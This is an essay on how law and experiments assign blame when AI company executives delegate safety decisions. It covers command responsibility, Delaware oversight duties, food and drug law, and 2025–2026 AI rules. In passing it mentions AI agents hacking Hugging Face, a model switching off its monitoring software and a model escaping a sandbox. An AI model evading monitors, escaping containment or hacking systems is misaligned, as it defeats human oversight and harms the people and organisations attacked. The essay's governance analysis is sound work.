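The treaty has different knowledge tests for military commanders and civilian superiors. A military commander can be guilty if he knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known". A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* describes this as a higher standard, meaning that civilians are harder to convict. The crimes must also concern activities within the civilian superior's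 effective responsibility and control.

A chief executive is a civilian, and if she read a clear written warning, she would be responsible even under the civilian test. If the warning was on page 180 of an appendix and she read only the summary, she might be responsible under the military test but not the civilian one. For moral blame, the military test seems the better guide, because she could have told her staff to put serious warnings on the first page. The stricter civilian test makes more sense where a court can send someone to prison.

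Under Article 28, a superior who knows of crimes must try to prevent or repress them, or submit the matter to the competent authorities for investigation and prosecution. The chief executive could have delayed the release, repaired the monitor or excluded hospitals. If she lacked the power to do any of these, she could at least have taken the warning to the board or a regulator.

### What the Bemba acquittal adds

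The treaty doesn't specify how much a superior has to do, and judges at the International Criminal Court disagreed about this in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo, whose troops committed murder, rape and pillage in the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later, its Appeals Chamber reversed the conviction by three votes to two.

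According to the International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties faced by "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". Bemba had limited power to investigate there and depended on cooperation with local authorities. The trial judges found that he had made no effort to refer the matter, but they did not address his argument that he had written to those authorities about the allegations.

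The majority also objected that the trial judges had held the poor results of Bemba's inquiries against him simply because he had started them. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) quotes the appeal judges as adding that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work.

If an executive leaves her safety team alone, it may do poor work, but if she intervenes, she may influence its conclusions. A sensible compromise is to correct the conditions of the work without touching the findings. She can add staff, extend a deadline or order access to a model, but she shouldn't ask the team to soften its report. If she does all this and the team still misses a fault, the majority's reasoning suggests that the missed fault alone isn't enough to condemn her.

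The majority made two further points that would help an executive. It said Bemba's measures were no less reasonable even if he acted partly to protect his troops' reputation. By the same reasoning, delaying a release would still count in an executive's favor even if she did it to avoid bad publicity. The majority also said the trial judges should have assessed Bemba's measures against the limited number of crimes actually proved, not everything his troops had allegedly done. An executive's response to the faulty monitor should likewise be judged by what it could do about that fault, not by every problem her company has had.

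The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had accepted Bemba's account of his difficulties uncritically, and noted that he couldn't point to any investigation he had tried and found impossible. An expert commenting in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* also thought the majority had set the bar "quite low", given that the treaty demands "all" necessary and reasonable measures. The appeal judges also disagreed about how readily to overturn a trial court's findings of fact. The acquittal is therefore a weak basis for a general rule that distant leaders have little responsibility.

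Most AI executives would struggle to use the distance argument anyway. The chief executive in the example could have stopped the release with a phone call. The argument would be more plausible if a customer were running a modified copy of the model on its own computers in another country, where she couldn't monitor it or switch it off.

### Where the military comparison fails

Courts couldn't simply extend Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers command responsibility, to AI companies. Under Article 22, judges may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy and must resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. Command responsibility can help us think about an executive's moral duties, but it doesn't make her criminally liable. Company directors have separate legal duties, which apply even if no employee has committed a war crime.

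The comparison is also weaker because the safety team in the example committed no crime. It gave an accurate warning and the chief executive ignored it. We can blame her for her own decision without holding her responsible for anyone else's. The doctrine is more useful when a safety team hides a bad result or does careless work and the executive fails to check, although even then the team's conduct may not be criminal.

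Executives also have less power over people than military commanders do. They can dismiss an employee but can't court-martial one, and the employee is free to resign. They also can't discipline a model as a commander disciplines a soldier. These limits should make us slower to blame an executive for everything her staff do. They are less of an excuse for budgets and release dates, which she can change without a commander's powers.

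### Whom the Navy held accountable in 2017

Two collisions in 2017 tested the Navy's rule that captains remain responsible for their ships. In June the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The Fitzgerald's captain, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin when his ship collided, while the McCain's captain, Alfredo Sanchez, was on the bridge.

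The Navy removed both men from command and charged them with negligent homicide, but later dropped those charges. Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the Navy abandoned its remaining case against Benson in 2019.

The captains had not created all the conditions on their ships. After the collisions, the US Government Accountability Office told Congress that some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week and that many training certifications for ships based in Japan had expired. The office had warned in 2015 that the heavy schedule of ships based overseas left too little time for training. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the McCain collision, attributed it to a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

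The Navy also held some more senior officers accountable. It removed no admirals until the second collision. Two days later, it removed Joseph Aucoin, the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, and then two more senior officers in the region. Thomas Rowden, the admiral responsible for preparing surface ships and their crews, left his post early, and the Navy Secretary censured him and Benson in 2019. The admirals lost posts and reputations, but the captains had also faced the possibility of prison.

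Under Article 0802, a captain's authority is supposed to be "commensurate with" the captain's responsibility. Benson had commanded the Fitzgerald for about five weeks at the time of its collision. He could decide when to wake up and whom to leave in charge of the bridge, and could be asked to account for both decisions, but he couldn't have given his crew the months of training they had missed before he arrived.

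A head of testing at an AI company is in the same position if an executive cuts her testing time from eight weeks to two and she then misses a dangerous fault. Dismissing her would leave the executive free to make the same decision again.

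## What does the law require of leaders who delegate?

US law has few rules about testing schedules, such as whether an executive may cut a head of testing's time from eight weeks to two. Judges are more likely to ask whether the company's leaders tried to learn about its dangers, and what they did once they knew. Many of the relevant rules come from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large US companies are incorporated.

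### The directors' duty to stay informed

The main rule takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud after paying doctors who sent it patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 William Allen, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law, though they don't have to catch every employee who breaks it.

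Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways for directors to breach this duty. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The directors won. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, but it had compliance staff, training and reports to the board.

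Directors who don't try to oversee the company breach their duty of loyalty, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) explains. Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, so shareholders have to prove bad faith. According to another law firm, Goodwin (2019), this means showing that directors were "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored red flags.

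Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. If a model deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would need a different kind of claim.

### When safety is central to the business

For years, almost any reporting system seemed enough to satisfy the duty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made it more demanding where safety is central to what a company sells. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three customers. Blue Bell had to recall all its ice cream and close its factories for months. Shareholders alleged that inspections had found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak, but there was no record of the board ever discussing them, according to Mondaq.

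Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety (Willkie, 2019). Managers reported to the board on operations, but they decided whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court held that the duty of oversight "would be a chimera" if this were enough. The directors also argued that Blue Bell had followed food regulations. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (Jones Day, 2019) explains that this argument failed because a company can nominally comply with regulations while its board monitors nothing.

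OpenAI's directors are in a better position than Blue Bell's were, because their safety committee can demand reports. But the chief executive doesn't have to tell the committee before a release that he has overruled his safety advisers, so, like Blue Bell's managers, he can decide whether the directors hear an important warning. A court might still find that the directors had tried to oversee safety, but they could remove the doubt by requiring him to report every such decision.

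The Court of Chancery applied the stricter approach to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. The D&O Diary (2021) reports that the court let shareholders proceed with claims that the board had no proper system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. The red flags included press reports about the crashes, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021). Press reports may therefore give directors a duty to ask questions, even if management has reported nothing.

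In the Boeing case, the judge, Morgan Zurn, thought it reasonable to infer that if the documents Boeing produced contained no evidence in the directors' defence, none existed (Weil, 2021). An AI company's directors who discuss a dangerous test result over dinner and keep no minutes could have trouble showing later that they discussed it.

Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, emphasise that even independent directors, who don't work for the company, may be personally liable in such cases. The Boeing suit settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The directors had faced the threat of personal liability, but their insurers paid the settlement. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

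### What executives owe

Executives make most AI safety decisions, but the Boeing ruling did little to define their duties. The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and let those against its directors proceed, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

In January 2023 another Chancery judge, Travis Laster, held that officers also have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that an officer must gather information about his own area and report red flags to his superiors or the board. A chief executive's area is the whole company. An officer usually has no duty to look for problems in a colleague's department, but he may have to report one if it is serious enough.

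If an AI company's head of safety is an officer, this duty would apply to her. She would have to report a finding that a model switches off its monitoring software, and the chief executive couldn't set it aside as a matter for the safety department. But Laster also required proof that an officer acted in bad faith. Within weeks he dismissed the whole McDonald's case, after finding that the directors had responded to the warnings. The ruling is therefore more useful as an account of an officer's duty than as evidence that shareholders can enforce it.

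### The right to rely on experts

Delaware law also protects directors who delegate. Under section 141(e) of its company statute, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. They can also rely on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

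This rule is sensible, since few directors could repeat a test for biological weapons themselves. But they have to read and consider the advice. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a 20-minute oral presentation from the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court denied them the protection, saying the law covers "good faith, not blind, reliance".

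If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a release and the board's committee relied on its report, the directors would have a good defence even if the report was wrong. If the directors knew the group had recommended against release and allowed it anyway, the report would be evidence against them. A board that wants legal protection therefore has a reason to prefer favourable advice, and the chief executive appoints the advisers. Directors could reduce this problem by hearing from any adviser who disagreed.

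Section 141(e) covers only directors, so a chief executive who also sits on the board can use it to defend her votes as a director but not her actions as an executive. It wouldn't help the chief executive in the hospital example anyway, because she rejected her experts' warning.

### Why shareholders rarely win

Courts have called oversight claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff (Boeing decision, quoted in Mondaq, 2021). Before shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, they usually have to show with specific facts that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. Often they have only the internal records they can obtain before the case begins. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* mentions claims against a drug company and a car parts maker that got past this stage, so Blue Bell and Boeing aren't the only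 exceptions.

A suit over the software company SolarWinds shows how much poor delegation the law tolerates. Hackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update in 2020, which exposed thousands of customers to attack. The directors had delegated cybersecurity oversight to two committees, and shareholders alleged that the full board had heard nothing about the subject for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. It accepted that reporting to the board had been poor, but found no sign of bad faith. It also noted that the shareholders hadn't accused SolarWinds of breaking any law on cybersecurity.

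An AI company's directors could use the same defence if a model escaped from a badly designed sandbox and no law set a standard for sandboxes. The defence will weaken as lawmakers adopt such standards.

The only person the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued over the SolarWinds attack was Timothy Brown, the company's head of security. It accused him and SolarWinds of misleading investors about how secure the company was. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest the following year. Brown had spent two years defending himself in court over the company's security, on which the directors had allegedly received no reports.

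### When an executive can be convicted without knowing

Food and drug law is much stricter with executives. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of a crime even if she didn't take part in it or know about it, provided she had the power to prevent or correct it.

The doctrine began with Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs, relabelled them and sold them to doctors. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or too weak. A jury convicted Dotterweich but couldn't agree about the company. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had placed the burden on people in a "responsible relation" to a public danger, because customers have no way to protect themselves. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, as he later would in General Yamashita's case. He objected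 that guilt is personal and that Congress hadn't clearly made Dotterweich's conduct a crime.

The Supreme Court dealt with delegation more directly in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse a year later, and wrote to Park about Baltimore. He asked his staff, who told him the executive in charge of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in 1972, they still found signs of rodents.

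Park testified that he had given the work to dependable subordinates and couldn't have done anything more constructive himself. The court upheld his conviction, reasoning that after Philadelphia he knew he couldn't depend on his system of delegation. His fine was only $250, but the decision established that an executive can't avoid conviction under this law just by showing that he gave the problem to someone competent.

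Under the doctrine, an executive can defend herself by showing that she had no power to prevent or correct the violation. This defence would fail in the hospital example, but it might succeed if no available test could have found the fault.

Courts can send executives to prison on this basis, though they seldom do. Two executives of Quality Egg, whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, were each sentenced to three months. Blue Bell's former president, Paul Kruse, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the company's listeria outbreak and agreed to pay $100,000. To sue Blue Bell's directors, shareholders had to allege bad faith.

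Prosecutors can't simply apply the doctrine to an AI release, because it depends on an underlying offence, such as selling contaminated food, for which Congress has allowed convictions without proof of intent. Some environmental laws use the same idea. Existing hacking laws are a poor substitute because they generally require intentional or knowing conduct (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026), and a company may not know that its agent is breaking into anything.

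### Whom the AI rules make responsible

Newer AI laws are clearer about what companies must do than about which executive must do it. For example, a California statute stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but it does not settle who inside a company should answer for the harm (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The European Union comes closest to settling this in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. In Commitment 8, companies that sign the code promise to define who is responsible for systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The code divides the work into four parts:

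- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run activities that create the risks, such as research or product development, own those risks and manage them.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not run any of those activities.
- Auditors or similar staff check whether the arrangements are adequate and report to the board or an independent body.

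A company that follows this plan is presumed to have met the part of the commitment that covers responsibilities. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An executive who cut a testing budget to almost nothing could therefore put the company in breach of the code, even if every responsibility had been assigned to someone.

Like OpenAI's own rules, the code allows a head of product to be responsible for the risks of her team's launch, since she has the most control over them. But it also requires a second executive, who has no product to sell, to monitor her work.

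The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the EU's AI Act behind it is binding. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine falls on the company that provides the model, not on the executives whose roles the code defines.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to name the executive who accepts a risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, so firm promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

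The law's fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Several violations would cost more, but a fine of this size seems unlikely to change a chief executive's mind about a valuable release.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and also penalizes companies. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

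Congress could still override the state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that senators were discussing a bill that would require developers to take reasonable precautions but stop states from enforcing some of their own rules. A House bill, the proposed FRONTIER Act, might override fewer of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

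### Protection for staff who report concerns

No one can ask an executive about a warning that never left the safety team. California's law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe this, even if they turn out to be wrong.

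Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on any investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This could also matter in a Delaware court, because a director who had received a report about a faulty monitor would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

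The protection is fairly narrow and may not cover a product engineer who notices a danger by accident or a contractor who rates a model's answers, although either might see a problem that the safety team has missed. They would have to rely on California's general protections for employees. The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so staff in New York also rely on general employment law.

Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers every year about their whistleblowing policy. In the United States, Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a seat in Congress in November, has proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

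### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement on how companies should control their most advanced models. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

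1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure problems are fixed.

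The fourth layer would give directors the kind of information that Blue Bell's board lacked. It would also require more of the committee than OpenAI's framework does, because the directors would have to make sure someone fixes each problem. But the accord doesn't require companies to name the executive who accepts a risk when a problem can't be fixed. Business Standard notes that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Companies would settle standards among themselves at regular meetings.

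The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Blumenthal is right that nobody can sue a company just for breaking the accord, but the accord could still matter in a lawsuit over something else. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards can affect US negligence cases, because courts judge companies by what was reasonable and not only by what was usual. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found the owner negligent, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

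A hospital harmed by a model could similarly argue that outside audits were a reasonable precaution, noting that the developer's chief executive had endorsed them at the White House. The developer could answer that it had signed a political statement, not a technical standard. The hospital would also have to show that an audit would probably have found the fault.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Two days after the signing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill with criminal penalties. According to MeriTalk, it would extend the main federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general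 could also ask a court to stop them.

A safety team's own reports could become central evidence under this test. Once OpenAI's testers had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the company could hardly deny knowing that Astra could hack, and the main question at trial would probably be whether the safeguards were reasonable. Without the words "had reason to know," a developer could lower its legal risk by running fewer tests.

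The bill's sponsors describe its effect on executives differently. Murphy says it would make "the heads of big AI companies" develop responsibly "or face prison time", while Hawley mostly refers to companies. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he says his legislation would "make the corporations liable" and let prosecutors charge companies that fail to create reasonable safeguards.

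A corporation can't go to prison, so Murphy's claim depends on prosecutors being able to charge individuals as well. Charging a chief executive would be easiest if she had personally approved the release of an agent after reading that its safeguards didn't work. It would be much harder if she had delegated the release and knew nothing about the safeguards, unless the law also made her liable because of her position, as food and drug law does.

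The bill is still a proposal. On 1 October, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley said in a news release carried by Targeted News Service that they had "announced" it. Crowell & Moring still listed it among possible legislation in mid-November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The Democrats will then control both houses, which may help Murphy, but Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto the bill.

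### Should executives be personally liable?

Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who used to run a food-supplement company, argues for personal liability in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He says that fines on companies are often too small to matter and that AI executives can make billions from decisions that put everyone else at risk. Because he was legally responsible for his supplements, he says, he worried about dangers that weren't on the safety checklist and made sure that problems reached him early.

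One businessman's memory is weak evidence that liability makes products safer. But his argument fits the problem of delegation, because an executive who could be punished for a fault she should have known about has a reason to look for it. Tsetis would reserve personal consequences for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public.

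Critics oppose holding even companies liable. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their race with China, and that blame belongs to the person who commits a crime. It compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) made a similar economic objection to an earlier Hawley bill that would have let consumers sue over harmful AI products.

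The getaway car is a fair comparison when criminals misuse a model that its developer has protected well. It doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's own agents did the hacking without a criminal directing them. The economic objection is harder to dismiss. An executive who risks prison may well delay a useful model, and the people it would have helped have no way to complain about the delay.

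Personal liability could also fall on the wrong person. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. An engineer who switches off a safeguard leaves a record, while the executive who demanded a faster launch may have left none. Dickinson Wright report that Florida's attorney general has instead targeted an executive, suing Altman personally alongside OpenAI, but no court has yet decided whether Altman is liable.

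Park's case suggests that a fairer way to decide who is responsible is to ask who had the power to prevent or correct the problem. In the hospital example, that would be the chief executive, not the testers, who could only warn her. If she had missed the warning through carelessness, a fine or a ban on running such a company might be a fairer penalty than prison. Britain already holds named senior bankers personally accountable in a similar way.

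| Source of the duty | What it requires | Who owes it | Penalty | Force at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | Try in good faith to monitor central risks and respond to red flags | Directors, and officers within their areas | Damages, payable to the company | Binding, but shareholders must prove bad faith |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Prevent or correct violations | Officers with the power to do so | Fine or prison | Binding under food and drug law and some other laws |
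| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | Assign and resource responsibility for systemic risks | Companies that sign | None in the code; fines on companies under the AI Act | Voluntary code beside a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; protect certain staff | Developers, with the fullest duties on large ones | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | In force |
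| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Set up four layers of control | Six companies | None | Voluntary |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Put reasonable safeguards on agents that can hack; don't run agents recklessly | Developers and operators | Civil and criminal | Proposed |

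## How does delegation weaken accountability?

Most laws that apply to AI safety place duties on companies without naming the executive who must answer for a harmful release. People without a judge's powers, such as directors, customers, journalists and the company's own staff, therefore assign much of the blame. Delegation can lead each of them to blame the wrong people.

### Blame moves to the delegate

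Economists study blame with the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others have no say. For *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran a version with groups of four students in Zurich. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give herself and player B 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. She could also leave the choice to B, who then had to choose and earned the same as A from either split.

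A receiver could then retaliate by giving up one point to remove up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. Both receivers stated in advance what they would remove in every situation, and a random draw decided which receiver's answers counted. Bartling and Fischbacher treated the deductions as a measure of blame.

When A chose the unequal split herself, receivers removed 4.27 points from her on average. When she delegated and B chose the same split, they removed 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from B. The receivers knew that A could have chosen the equal split and had delegated the decision instead, so she hadn't deceived them.

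Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating. When receivers could punish, 56% of A players delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. After punishment, A players could also expect more points from delegating (5.93) than from choosing the equal split (4.80) or the unequal one (4.73). In other groups, which played ten rounds, receivers continued to spare A, and A players delegated 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

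Bartling and Fischbacher propose a way to calculate each player's responsibility for an unequal split. They start with the probability of that split before anyone moves, then divide responsibility in proportion to how much each player's choice raises the probability toward 100%. In the main experiment, 17% of A players chose the unequal split and 56% delegated the decision. Of the B players who received it, 40% chose the unequal split. The starting probability was therefore about 39% (0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40). Delegating raised it to 40%, and B's choice raised it to 100%. On these figures, A bore about 2% of the responsibility and B about 98%.

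A's share of the responsibility depends on how predictable B's choice is. If 95% of B players chose the unequal split and A players behaved as before, the same formula would give A more than 80% of the responsibility. By this measure, an executive who passes a release decision to a deputy who approves almost everything bears most of the responsibility for the approval.

Executives usually choose their delegates. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either shared money with a recipient themselves or hired an agent to do it. Recipients received less when agents decided, and often almost nothing. As Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation, the person who delegates feels less responsible, while the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. An executive at an AI company could get a similar result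 without asking anyone to ignore a danger, by replacing a cautious head of testing with one known for quick approvals.

Receivers in the Zurich experiment had lost money, which might have affected their judgement. In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), an onlooker decided the punishment instead. The first player could divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary. If the first player kept all $10, onlookers took $5.22 from her on average. If she sold the right for $10, which also left the poorer player with nothing, they took $4.30.

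Onlookers based their punishment of the first player more on the price she charged for control of the money than on how much the poorer player received. When she sold for $5 and the buyer kept the other $5, they took only $1.27 from her, compared with $0.78 when the buyer gave it to the poorer player. Mild punishment seems fair because she took no more than half for herself, but she also sold control to someone with an obvious reason to keep the rest.

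Coffman's participants each played every role. Those who sold the right themselves were somewhat more lenient towards other sellers, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. If the same is true of company boards, directors who are executives elsewhere may be more lenient towards a chief executive who delegated. In a related game about taking money, however, involving a third party made no significant difference to the punishment.

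Oexl's *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups* (2012) describes an experiment, run with Zachary Grossman in California, in which the first player could divide $20 equally among four people or choose one of two unfair splits. If the first player delegated, the intermediary could choose only between the unfair splits, which differed in which receiver got $2 and which got nothing. Receivers still took less from the first player when she delegated. They took $1.72 from the intermediary, compared with $0.95 when the first player chose an unfair split herself.

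In another version, the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two unfair splits, and the deductions from him hardly rose. People seem to blame a delegate more only when he has some choice, however trivial. This fits poorly with Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, which assigns no responsibility to someone who can't make the bad outcome more likely.

| Experiment | Taken from the first player when she chose the selfish option herself | Taken from her when she delegated or sold the choice | Taken from the intermediary |
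|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, intermediary free to be fair | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 3.96 points |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, a die decided | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | No human intermediary |
| Oexl, intermediary chose between two unfair splits | $2.58 | $1.92 | $1.72 |
| Oexl, intermediary could only start a random draw | $2.17 | $1.64 | $1.20 |
| Coffman, right to divide sold for $10 | $5.22 | $4.30 | No such option |

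Delegating to someone who was free to be fair cut the first player's punishment by 69%. The cut was about 26% when Oexl's intermediary could choose only who suffered more, and about 18% in Coffman's $10 sale, which left the buyer nothing to share. The games differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but I think the most likely explanation is that more blame shifts to the delegate when she has a real choice, and some shifts even when she has none. A company could therefore protect its executives from a little of the blame by creating a safety post with no power. The person who takes the post may not expect this, since Oexl found that intermediaries underestimated how much they would be blamed.

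We can't infer from these experiments how much blame delegation shifts inside a company. The stakes were small, most players were students, and nobody had a reputation to lose. Directors can also question an executive before they judge her, which the receivers couldn't do. But the receivers knew exactly who had made each decision, and people outside an AI company rarely do.

Bartling and Fischbacher also deliberately removed the ordinary reasons for delegating, such as expertise, from their experiment. An executive who gives a biologist a test for biological-weapons risks usually makes harm less likely. In that case, Bartling and Fischbacher's formula would assign the executive no responsibility if the biologist made a mistake. That may be too lenient, because the executive also sets the budget and deadline and chooses the biologist. The formula doesn't include these decisions, and Player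 A in the experiment didn't have to make them.

Delegating only the announcement of a decision may protect an executive less than delegating the decision itself. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson communicated an unfair split, and receivers punished both.

A company's announcements can reveal that blame is shifting to its safety team. If the chief executive presents successful launches as his decisions, but the safety team is first described as a decision-maker after something goes wrong, outsiders should ask who approved the release. The team's appearance alone is weak evidence that blame is shifting, because specialists may just be better at explaining a technical fault.

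### A duty without the power to carry it out

A delegate may also have to answer for work she never had the power to do properly. Interview studies of AI ethics staff from 2019 to 2023 found many people in this position. Those staff belonged to an earlier generation of teams than the ones now testing models for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) talked to people leading ethics work inside technology companies. They call these people "ethics owners" because, in company language, a person who owns a project is responsible for it, often across several divisions. But an ethics owner may need other people's budgets and staff to fix each problem.

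The interviews also revealed a risk that ethics work would be made to fit the industry's existing beliefs. Metcalf and colleagues identify these as meritocracy (trust in the judgement of talented people), technological solutionism (the belief that technology can fix social problems) and market fundamentalism (the belief that markets should decide). An ethics owner in such a company would find it much easier to propose a filter for a harmful product than cancelling it, because a filter gives engineers a problem to solve and lets the company keep selling the product.

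Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. The practitioners commonly complained of a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs between ethics and performance, and incentives that conflicted with their work. Many organisations acted only after outside pressure, such as press coverage. Staff in these organisations have a duty to prevent harm but get the means to do so only after the harm becomes public.

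For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They found that these workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches. The companies rewarded progress on metrics, but ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations, which OpenAI's safety staff have also experienced, broke up the relationships the ethics workers depended on. Raising concerns carried considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

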